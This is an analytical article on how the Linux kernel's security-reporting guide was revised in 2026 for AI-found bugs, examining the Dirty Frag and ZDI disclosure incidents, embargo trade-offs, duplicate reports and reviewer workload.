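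Leaving the reproducer out of a report delays attackers by an uncertain amount. A language model that can find a bug without help may well be able to write a working reproducer from a report that names the faulty function, so withholding the reproducer is less useful for the easiest bugs. Some bugs are much harder to exploit than to find, and for those a missing reproducer could delay an attacker by days or weeks.

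#### Quiet fixes and the distributions

On 29 April Tarreau had described a compromise that he was increasingly using. He removed unneeded details from the note describing a change, merged the fix and issued a release. Users could then get a safe version without an embargo, and attackers got less help from the note.

On 15 May, in the message that Greg KH answered, Yves-Alexis Perez objected from the distributions' side that such notes also hide security fixes from the software's packagers and users. Distributions don't have time to study every change in every project, so they miss some important ones if nobody warns them.

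Kroah-Hartman replied that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act would require all projects to report their security fixes from the end of 2027, which he acknowledged was 18 months away. Distributions could then use that information to pick out the changes they needed.

His reply did not solve the immediate problem. CVE identifiers help in the meantime, but the kernel's volunteers normally assign them only after a fix is public. Until then, a distribution's maintainers may not know that a fix is urgent, while an attacker who reads the changes closely can work out what it prevents. The maintainers are at a further disadvantage because they need to recognise every important fix, and an attacker needs only one that is useful.

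### Dirty Frag, May 2026

Dirty Frag is a pair of kernel flaws that together let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The attempt to keep them secret failed the same week Torvalds and Tarreau were debating the new rule, and Peisach used the case as his example.

Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, found the flaws in late April. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* describes their effect as similar to that of Copy Fail, the earlier kernel bug. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that Kim told the kernel's maintainers privately on 29 and 30 April, and that he also sent patches to the public networking list. Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported one of the two flaws about nine hours after Kim did.

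At this stage the patches were public, but the fact that they fixed a serious security problem was still private. On 5 May the fix for one of the flaws entered the networking developers' public source tree. Two days later Kim sent the details and an exploit to linux-distros, the distributions' private list, under an embargo until 12 May.

The embargo failed on its first day, 7 May, when somebody else published details and an exploit for one of the flaws. Kim then released his full account of both. The Record's *Dirty Frag* says he did so after consulting Linux maintainers and at their request, while Help Net Security says the distributions' maintainers had agreed to it.

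Most users had no complete fix at that point. On 8 May, Greg KH (2026) reported in *Dirty Frag* that the latest stable kernels fixed the first flaw, but no released kernel yet fixed the second. By then AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had published patches and temporary protections, according to The Record. SUSE, Debian, Fedora and Amazon Linux were still working on theirs.

#### What the participants dispute

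Kim wrote that the embargo had been broken and that a third party had independently published the exploit. SiCk (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, denied that his exploit came from a leak. He said he had read the public fix after Brad Spengler, a security researcher, publicly compared the flaw to Copy Fail. SiCk recognised what the fix prevented, wrote an exploit and published it on 7 May. He said he had never seen Kim's account, had no contact with anyone under the embargo and didn't know when it ended. He apologised to Kim for undermining his work.

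SiCk told iTnews that he couldn't break an embargo he had never agreed to. His account explains at least one of the circulating exploits, but he didn't claim it explained all of them. The Record reported that nobody knew who the third party was.

Sam James, a Gentoo Linux developer, thanked SiCk for correcting the record and added that the case showed how quickly people were turning fixes into exploits (James, 2026, *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*). Here it took at most two days after the fix entered the networking tree.

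Peisach complained that publicity had drawn attention to a bug with no patch or CVE. Tarreau replied that this was not how it had worked, but didn't elaborate. Kim's announcement had also said that no patch existed. That was fair for the second flaw, which no released kernel fixed, but misleading for the first, because its fix had been in a public tree for two days.

#### How well secrecy worked

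The Dirty Frag case partly supports Torvalds's view. A second researcher reported one of the flaws within hours, and a third person rediscovered it from the public fix. The embargo was set for five days but did not protect anyone for that long. It also began after the developers had published the fix, too late to keep the flaw from people who read kernel patches.

The case is weaker evidence about AI. SiCk told iTnews that he used no AI to find the vulnerability, and the published accounts don't establish whether Kim or Chen did. But the security company Theori had found Copy Fail with its own AI tools, and The Record reports that Theori's scanning had also found other vulnerabilities in the same area, which the company was keeping private. Some of these may have been the Dirty Frag flaws, but Theori did not say so.

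The case also doesn't show that attackers had the flaws before 7 May. Help Net Security reported in an 11 May update that Microsoft was seeing limited attacks that might involve either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail, but by then the exploits were public. An exploit for Copy Fail came out on 29 April, and by 1 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added the flaw to its list of those being used by attackers. Peisach would expect this timing, but it doesn't show whether some attackers had started earlier.

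A related flaw called Fragnesia followed on 13 May. Its finders put exploit code on GitHub, apparently without first telling the kernel's developers or the distributions. Schaumann (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, accepted that embargoes were rapidly becoming less useful but objected to publishing an exploit without any notice. To him, doing so looked like a way to promote an AI bug-finding service. Someone can believe that long embargoes no longer work and still want the developers to have a day or two before exploit code appears.

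Kim concluded that the fix for Dirty Frag had accidentally exposed the Fragnesia flaw, but Fragnesia's finders said that every version affected by Dirty Frag was vulnerable. Another argument for working in public, made in Tarreau's May guide, is that a small closed group is less likely to produce the best fix, because it may overlook legitimate uses of the code and can't test as widely. If Kim was right, public review didn't catch the problem with the Dirty Frag fix in time, even though the fix had been on a public list for days. But reviewers who don't know that a patch closes a security hole may not check it for a second one, so fixing a hole quietly in public can lose some of the benefit of public review.

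### The Zero Day Initiative's reports, October 2026

Five months later, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) made several private bug reports public, apparently by mistake. ZDI buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them on to the developers responsible. On 20 and 21 October it sent six reports to maintainers and public mailing lists. Five were about the kernel and one was about ConnMan, a separate program that manages network connections. Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026) quotes the news site Phoronix, which thought the posting was a mistake because Kroah-Hartman had replied to each report to ask about it.

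*Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that one of the six flaws came with a working exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of the system. The support company TuxCare got the exploit to work on several popular distributions. No fix for that flaw had yet reached Torvalds's tree. Two others were in the kernel's file-sharing server, and ZDI rated them 9.0 out of 10 for severity. For a flaw in a graphics driver, only the report's title was public.

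According to Phoronix, someone else had already reported the flaw with the exploit to the kernel's developers the week before, and the developers expected to post a patch soon. One known rediscovery among five kernel bugs is too little data to estimate a rate, and other people may have found the other four without telling anyone.

The case shows that a bug valuable enough for a company to handle privately can be rediscovered within days. Neither Mascellino nor Slashdot mentions AI, so the case can't show that AI-found bugs in particular are no longer secret.

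The accident also roughly indicated what happens when attackers can read a report before users have a fix. When the security company Sysdig published an analysis on 24 October, three or four days after the posting, nobody had reported an attack. AlmaLinux had patched kernels in testing on 23 October but hadn't yet released them. This is mildly reassuring compared with Copy Fail, which was on CISA's list within two days. But attacks can go unnoticed for much longer than four days, and defenders had been warned too.

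According to Mascellino, the flaw that had an exploit was in code that the Dirty Frag fix had missed. It therefore remained open despite public attention since May, although at least two sources had found it by October.

### Alerting new attackers or leaving users exposed

Whether to report a bug publicly depends on how much harm the report would add and how much sooner it would bring a fix. Suppose developers would publish a fix after S days if they worked in private and after P days if they worked in public. Let e be the expected harm per day from attackers who already know about the bug, and n the extra harm per day from attackers who would learn about it from a public report.

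Before the fix appears, private handling leads to harm of e × S, and public handling to (e + n) × P. Public handling is safer if

n × P < e × (S − P).

The left side is the harm from alerting new attackers, and the right side is the harm from leaving users exposed to existing ones for longer. If a private fix takes eight days and a public one takes five, public handling is safer only if n is less than 60% of e. If the private fix takes five days and the public one takes four, n has to be less than 25% of e. If working in public saves no time, it can't make users safer from that bug, however many attackers already know about it.

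Torvalds's premise is incomplete, because even when one attacker has certainly found a bug, secrecy can still protect users from other attackers. His argument also needs the claim, which he made in his email, that bugs are harder to deal with in private. The participants gave no figures for the difference. Kernel developers often merge a fix within a few days, which limits how much time publicity can save on a bug they notice immediately. But when duplicates delay the reading of every report, S grows for all the bugs in the queue, including those that nobody found with AI.

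The comparison stops when the fix appears, but users remain at risk until they install the update, and Dirty Frag showed that attackers can learn from the fix itself. This risk exists however the developers handled the report. An embargo can shorten this period by giving distributions time to prepare their updates, a benefit of secrecy that the formula doesn't count. Dirty Frag's embargo was supposed to do this but failed.

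Tarreau's remark about script kiddies makes n especially important. If unskilled attackers do the most damage, new attackers could cause more harm than those who already have the bug, and public handling would have to save a lot of time to make up for that harm. Withholding the reproducer is meant to keep n low. Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and the ZDI posting can't show how well this works, because somebody published an exploit in all three cases.

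For a minor bug that a popular model finds with an obvious prompt, both kinds of harm are small, and working in public spares the maintainers some effort. If a severe flaw took someone weeks of unusual work to find, attackers are less likely to know about it, and a public report could reveal it to many who would not have found it themselves. It therefore makes sense to keep it private while the developers write a fix. The decision is harder for a severe flaw that anybody's tool can find in an afternoon. Some attackers may well know about it already, but many more would want it, so the better choice depends on how many days of exposure a public report would save.

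## What reporters are now asked to do, and whether it reduces duplicates

The kernel's guide requires everyone who finds a bug with AI to follow the same procedure, rather than weigh these harms for each bug. They must send the fix to the public mailing lists and keep the reproducer private. Tarreau added the procedure in May 2026 and reworked it in November.

### Reporting before May 2026

Tarreau's first change in response to AI was a firmer plain-text rule, which he proposed on 29 November 2025. AI-generated reports were arriving in "gimmicky formats" that developers could read only with an online viewer, where nobody should paste a confidential report. In April, Tarreau explained to reporters how to find the maintainers' addresses, hoping that the team would no longer have to look them up for 90% of reports.

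After the April changes, reporters were asked to email the maintainers privately, copy the security list, and include the reproducer. They could also include a fix if they had one. According to the Linux kernel documentation, even a working exploit was "extremely helpful", and the team promised not to release it without the reporter's consent. Reports stayed private until the developers had settled on a fix, unless the reporter decided that the exemption for widely available scanners applied.

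### The text of May 2026

In his draft of 26 April, Tarreau advised people to take an issue straight to the public lists if it was clearly trivial and publicly discoverable, but he did not include a general rule that AI-found bugs be treated as public. After Torvalds's email, Tarreau wrote that anyone who had "resorted to AI assistance" to identify a bug must treat it as public. He acknowledged in the next sentence that reporters "may have valid reasons to believe it is not", but the text made no allowance for those reasons and no longer included the exception he had wanted for unusual work.

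Reporters are now asked to send AI-found bugs to the maintainers and a public list. They are asked to mention that they have a reproducer, but to wait for a maintainer to request it before sharing it. They must also get their tools to propose a fix, and test it, before reporting a bug.

This left some problems unresolved. On 8 May Tarreau called the reproducers "a gray zone", because maintainers needed them but sending them privately took a second message. He also wanted AI reports to stay off the security list, yet the May text required anyone writing to two or fewer people to copy that list. Someone who used AI to find a bug in a driver with one maintainer could reasonably have concluded that both instructions applied. When Corbet accepted the text, Tarreau replied that he wasn't fond of how it spread the choice between public and private reporting over several sections, and that he planned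 to rework it.

### The rewrite of November 2026

Torvalds merged the rework on Sunday 29 November, shortly before he released Linux 7.4-rc5, according to Goodtech's *Linux 7.4*. Rudra reports that the largest of the 14 patches only put paragraphs in a better order, and that the other 13 changed one paragraph each.

The main change for AI-found bugs is that reporters are asked to post the fix publicly but send the report privately to the maintainers. The public post describes the problem but leaves out how anyone could exploit it. The private report comes with the reproducer and a pointer to the public patch, so that the maintainers can match the two. The guide, as Pogorelec quotes it, says that secrecy "would protect nobody" in such cases. It also states that people who follow the procedure "will never be blamed for it". This assurance matters because security researchers often consider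 it irresponsible to publish a fix for a serious flaw without warning.

For an AI-found bug, the three versions compare like this:

| Version of the guide | Report | Fix | Reproducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2026 | Private, to the maintainers and the security list | Optional, in the private report | In the private report |
| May 2026 | Public, to the maintainers and a mailing list | Public, after the reporter has tested it | Private, if a maintainer asks |
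| November 2026 | Private, to the maintainers, with a pointer to the fix | Public, without exploit details | In the private report |

The full report has therefore become private again, even though the developers still treat the bug as public.

Posting the fix openly also puts it through automated checks. Several subsystems automatically build and test patches sent to the mailing lists, and hold them back until they pass. An automated reviewer called Sashiko reads them too. Rudra notes that a privately sent fix misses these checks and ends up on the lists anyway, so its problems surface later.

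#### The seven-day limits

The maintainers or the security team will most likely drop a report if the reporter doesn't answer their questions within seven days. A reporter who resends an unanswered report after a week must now say that it is a second attempt. Antipov (2026), in *Нашли дыру в Linux с помощью ИИ — забудьте о секретности*, explains that the embargo limits of seven and fourteen days still apply to bugs that aren't public. AI-found bugs count as public, so they get no embargo.

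The deadline for answers means the "drive-by" reporters Torvalds complained about at least have to stay around and run the tests. They can still ask the model to answer the maintainer's questions if they don't understand the finding.

#### The rule for first reports

Newcomers must send a single report, copy the security team, and wait until somebody confirms that the report is in good shape. If they don't, they may get no reply.

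Suppose a newcomer's tool produces 30 findings overnight, and ten of them already have public fixes. Under the old rules, the team might have received all 30. Now it receives one, and can tell the newcomer to check the other 29 before sending more. The wait also gives other people's fixes time to appear. So the rule limits how many duplicates one careless newcomer can send, but it doesn't stop 30 newcomers from each sending the same bug, which could easily happen if they all start with the finding their tool rates most serious.

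#### Reporting privately when unsure

Tarreau kept the advice to report privately when in doubt, which refers to doubt about whether a bug is serious enough to count as a security bug, not whether somebody else has found it. In May, this advice conflicted with the AI rule. AI users who were unsure about a bug's severity were supposed to report it privately under the advice but treat it as public under the rule.

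The November split mostly removes the conflict. The fix goes out with a neutral description, and the maintainers can judge the severity from the private report. But there is still no exception for a dangerous flaw that took weeks of unusual work to find. The rule also relies on reporters saying that they used AI, and a reporter who wants an embargo can leave that out.

### One AI-found bug under the November rules

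In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Chloe each used an AI tool and found the same flaw in a network driver. Under the November rules, Ana would do roughly the following:

1. She has her tool read the threat model, then checks for herself that an ordinary user can trigger the flaw.
2. She updates her copy of the source and confirms that the flaw is still there. She writes down the exact version or commit ID, which identifies one particular state of the source. The developers won't process a report that says only "latest mainline".
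3. She has the tool write a reproducer and a fix. She runs the reproducer, applies the fix and runs it again. She also finds the change that introduced the flaw and names it in a "Fixes:" line.
4. She emails the patch to the driver's maintainers and the public networking list. Her description says that the driver copies a packet without checking its length, and that the patch adds the check. She doesn't explain how to turn this into an attack. She leaves out the security team, because nobody should copy it on public messages.
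5. She writes privately to the maintainers with the affected versions, the likely impact, the reproducer and a pointer to her patch. As this is her first report, she copies the security team and holds back her other findings. If the reproducer is too long for the email, she attaches it as plain-text source files. The developers don't accept archives, binaries or PDFs.
6. Automated tests run on the public patch while a maintainer reviews it. Ana answers questions within a week, and the fix goes out as soon as it is ready.

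If Ana can't write a fix, she can presumably still send the private report, since Pogorelec lists a proposed fix as welcome but not required. But then nobody else can see that the developers know about the flaw until a maintainer posts a patch.

### Which duplicates openness can prevent

Torvalds's fifth premise is that a private list makes duplication worse because reporters can't see each other's reports. Ana's patch is public, so when Ben's tool finds the same flaw the next day, he can search the networking list for the driver's file name and find her patch. He can then apply it and run his own reproducer. If the crash goes away, he has nothing to report, though he could tell the list that he tested her fix. If the crash remains, he has found either a different bug or a case that Ana's patch misses, and the maintainers need to hear about it. Under the old rules, he couldn't have learned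 any of this and would have sent a full report.

Public reporting doesn't prevent a duplicate if Ben finds the flaw on the same morning as Ana, while she is still testing her fix. The demand for a tested patch makes this more likely. If she spends two days on the patch before posting it, nobody else can see during that time that she has found the flaw. Tarreau had seen up to three reports of one issue arrive within two days.

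It also makes no difference to Chloe, who finds the flaw a week later in an old copy of the source. The fix would have been in Torvalds's tree by then under any version of the rules, and she only had to update her copy to get it.

Public handling can therefore prevent only duplicates sent after the first finder posts a patch and before the fix would have become public anyway. This period is short because the kernel's developers usually fix a reported bug within days. Even during this period, a later finder has to look for the posted patch before reporting the bug, or the duplicate will still be sent.

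To see how much depends on looking, suppose 20 people find bugs that somebody else has already found. Four of them do so before the first finder has posted a patch. Another six do so while the patch is on a public list under the new rules, but would still have been private under the old ones. The last ten do so after the fix would have been public in any case. These numbers are invented. The number of duplicates the maintainers receive depends on how many of the 20 check the mailing lists and the current source before writing:

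| Finders who check first | Duplicates under private handling | Duplicates under public handling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Half | 15 | 12 |
| All | 10 | 4 |

If half the finders check, making the fixes public would prevent three duplicates. Getting the other half to check would prevent five, even with private handling. Doing both would prevent eleven.

Torvalds argued for handling reports in public, but that would not have prevented most of the duplicates he cited. The fixes he mentioned on 17 May had already been public for a week or a month, so those reporters could have checked, and either didn't or missed the fix.

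Maintainers can't tell from duplicate reports whether most finders check for an existing fix, because a person who checks and finds one doesn't write to the list. If 100 people rediscover a fixed bug and 90 of them look it up, the maintainers still receive ten pointless reports. They would receive the same ten if only ten people had found the bug and none had checked.

Checking for a fix that is still waiting on a mailing list is also harder than it sounds. Ben won't see Ana's fix by updating his source, because nobody has merged it yet. The rule against describing how to exploit a flaw makes her patch less useful to attackers, but it also makes the patch a little harder for honest finders to recognise. Ben won't find it by searching for the kind of attack his tool described, so he has to search by file or function name and compare the code.

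The new procedure should also make duplicates easier to spot when they do arrive. If Ana and Ben both send patches that change the same three lines, the match is fairly obvious, even if they describe the flaw very differently.

### Whether reporters and their tools read the guide

AI tools might use the guide even if many of their users never read it. On 6 May Tarreau told Torvalds that AI tools seemed "pretty good at swallowing our doc updates", and that the developers could therefore now write instructions that reporters would mostly follow. He based this on the reports he was seeing and gave no figures.

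This could reduce late duplicates more than anything else in the guide. The older text already asked reporters to check that the code had not changed since the version where they found the bug. A person can easily skip that step, but an agent with access to the source can do it in seconds. The May guide did not itself mention searching the mailing lists for a pending patch. An agent could do that too, which would make Ben's duplicate as easy to avoid as Chloe's.

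By November Tarreau was less satisfied. According to Rudra, he wrote that a fair number of the reports reaching the security list came from senders who had clearly never read the guide. He thought one reason was that the networking documentation and the general instructions for submitting patches also gave the list's address, so a person or a tool could find it there without seeing the rules. He removed the address from both.

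The two observations are compatible. A tool may follow the guide well once it has read it, but it may never read it if the user asks only for vulnerabilities and an address to send them to. Removing the extra addresses should direct more people to the guide, although old copies of the documentation remain online and in the training data of existing models.

### What a tested patch saves a maintainer

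Torvalds wanted reporters to write a patch and add "real value" to what the AI had done. According to the older guide, even a tested fix that turns out to be wrong can save maintainers time, because it makes the bug easier to understand. It shows where the reporter thinks the mistake is and what has to change to stop the reproducer from working. If the patch is in the right format, a maintainer can merge it without several rounds of corrections, and the reporter gets credit for both finding and fixing the bug.

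But this reasoning assumed that whoever wrote the patch had studied the bug. According to the guide, reporters almost always had an accurate idea of how to fix a bug because they had spent a long time studying it. Someone whose tool found the bug and wrote the fix overnight may not have studied it at all. In his May text, Tarreau gives a different reason to expect a decent patch: many AI tools are "better at writing code than evaluating it". Kroah-Hartman, whom Tarreau quoted on 8 May, also thought that language models could provide fixes very easily.

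A wrong patch can make more work for the maintainer than no patch. Suppose Ana's tool adds a check where the crash happens, but the mistake is in another function that passes on a bad length. Her reproducer no longer triggers the crash, so the patch seems to work. The maintainer has to notice the problem, explain it to Ana, and then review her next attempt or write the fix themselves. If the maintainer doesn't notice, the flaw remains and may be harder to find.

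A simple calculation shows when patches save time on average. Let w be the time a maintainer needs to understand a bug and write a fix, and r the time needed to review somebody else's patch. Let q be the chance that the patch is right, and x the extra time it takes to explain what is wrong with a bad one. With no patch, the maintainer spends w. With a patch, the maintainer spends r, plus a further w + x if it is wrong. The patch saves time on average if

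qw > r + (1 − q)x.

If a maintainer needs three hours to write a fix, an hour to review one and half an hour to explain a mistake, patches save time as long as at least 43% of them are right. If the bug would take the maintainer only an hour to fix and a review takes 45 minutes, the figure rises to about 83%. A patch is therefore most useful for a difficult bug, where the AI is also more likely to get it wrong. Both figures would be lower if the calculation included the older guide's point that even a wrong patch can help a maintainer understand the problem, and higher if it included wrong patches that nobody catches.

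OpenNET's *Latest Linux kernel releases* (2026) reproduces pull requests, the messages in which maintainers ask Torvalds to merge a batch of changes, and two from November show some of the work involved. On 5 November David Hildenbrand sent a batch of memory-management fixes and wrote that Anthropic had reported most of the problems. Developers had found others "while reworking proposed fixes". A pull request of 24 November for ext4, a widely used filesystem, included a huge number of bug fixes, most of them AI-generated. Most of its new lines were tests, which, according to the message, made it safer to validate such patches.

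### Duplicate patches

If everyone who reports a bug also has to send a patch, duplicate reports can become duplicate patches. Three people who find the same flaw in a network driver on the same morning may send three different fixes. One checks the packet's length in the driver, another checks it in the function that calls the driver, and the third makes the buffer bigger. The maintainer has to work out that all three address the same flaw, then either choose one or ask somebody to combine two.

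Merging more than one patch for the same bug can cause damage. Suppose some code fails to free a piece of memory, and two people each submit a patch that frees it in a different place. Either patch works alone, but together they free the memory twice, which is a more serious bug than the original leak.

Public patches do have an advantage over private reports here, because other developers and automated reviewers can see all three. Someone besides the maintainer can point out that the patches overlap, and an author who sees an earlier patch can withdraw their own. With private reports, a few people on the security team had to do that work.

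Sometimes developers can avoid both the reports and the patches by deleting the code. In late November Kroah-Hartman asked Torvalds to delete vme_user, a driver with no remaining users. He wrote in the pull request that the language models were "falling all over themselves" to find security bugs in it. Deleting the driver prevents future duplicate reports about it, but this works only for code that nobody needs. For old code that stays, the guide does not require private reports of bugs in a file that has only one maintainer and has not changed for more than a year.

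### What has happened since May

The clearest sign that the rules had reduced duplication would be fewer duplicates on the security list and in maintainers' inboxes. Tarreau gave the last count of these in early May, when the team was seeing about one duplicate a day. Several figures have appeared since, but they measure other things.

#### CVEs per release

The number of CVEs that developers fix in each release has risen sharply. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman published a graph of the increase in August. According to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз*, versions 6.9 to 6.19 averaged about 500, every version from 7.0 on had more than 1,000, and the number per release was approaching 2,000. Asked whether these vulnerabilities were new or fixed, Kroah-Hartman answered "Fixed". Many of the bugs may have been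 in the code for years, so the rise doesn't mean that each version is several times less secure than the last.

Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* describes the maintainers as "completely overwhelmed", but CVE counts don't include duplicate reports. The graph would look the same whether the share of duplicates had stayed constant or halved. If the share had stayed constant while the number of bugs tripled, the maintainers would be reading three times as many duplicates.

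#### The size of releases

Torvalds's weekly letters also mention a lot of AI-related work. In August he attributed the number of fixes in a late 7.2 release candidate to reviews by various AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. In September he half-jokingly blamed AI for another large release candidate, 7.3-rc2. Constantin pointed out that the kernel already had a tag that could have shown whether he was right, but that nobody had checked it (*Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, 2026).

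The size of a kernel release is a poor guide to AI activity. The first release candidate for version 7.4 was the largest in the kernel's history, but Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) attributes much of its size to automated changes with Coccinelle, a program that applies one simple edit throughout the source. Size is an even poorer guide to duplicates, because developers normally merge one fix for each bug and the rejected copies never appear in a release.

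#### Torvalds's remarks of 8 November

Torvalds's most optimistic comment came with Linux 7.4-rc2, much of which he said was driven by AI fixes. He passed on a claim by Alexei Starovoitov, who leads work on the BPF subsystem, that fixes there were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds called this "lovely if true". He thought most other areas hadn't reached that point, but that the situation might be starting to improve.

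Tom's Hardware described the BPF fixes as AI-written. In his letter, however, Torvalds compared fixes with reports but did not say who or what had written the BPF fixes.

The comparison may be evidence about duplicates, depending on what Starovoitov counted. If he counted every report, including repeats, a large number of duplicates would have kept reports ahead of fixes, so his claim would suggest that BPF receives few of them. If he counted each bug once, the comparison isn't evidence either way. The new rules could also have contributed to the result. Since May the guide has encouraged AI users to send a fix along with the finding, so a bug that would once have arrived as a report may now arrive as a patch. Fixes could then overtake reports even if no fewer people were finding the same bug.

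#### The load on reviewers

Reviewers have seen less relief. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that a reviewer gave up those duties because of poor AI patches, saying that too much time was already being wasted and "we're only at the start of this". In November Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at Arm, told the kernel mailing list that he would generally review patches only in the areas he maintains. He told The Register, as quoted by Slashdot, that AI-generated work had gone from something he saw once a week to "half of what I see in review". The maintainer of the drivers for real-time clocks, the chips that keep time while a computer is off, told Torvalds on 1 November that several sets of fixes written by language models were still waiting for review.

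These accounts suggest that asking for patches has moved some of the work from the people who read reports to those who review code. They don't show how many of the patches were duplicates, because patches for different bugs can overload reviewers just as much. They also can't show that the May rules caused the increase, because the tools were getting better at writing code at the same time.

The figures compare as follows:

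| Figure | What it counts | Whether it measures duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs per release | Different vulnerabilities that developers have fixed | No |
| Size of a release | Changes of all kinds that Torvalds has merged | No |
| BPF fixes compared with reports | Speed of fixing in one subsystem | Only if the reports include repeats |
| Patches waiting for review | All patches, including rejected and repeated ones | Only if someone separates out the repeats |
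| Tarreau's daily count | Repeat reports that reached the security team | Yes, but only up to early May |

A new count would be most useful if the team also recorded what was already public when each duplicate arrived. If most duplicates now arrive in the first hours, before anyone has posted a patch, openness is working about as well as it can. If most still arrive after the fix is in Torvalds's tree, the problem is that reporters don't check for an existing fix.

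An OpenAI experiment may offer another way to measure the overlap. According to Antipov, the company presented the experiment in early November, and in it AI found 948 kernel vulnerabilities that could give a local user extra privileges. If the developers recorded how many of those vulnerabilities other people had also reported, and when, they would have a far larger sample than the few weeks of email the rule is based on.
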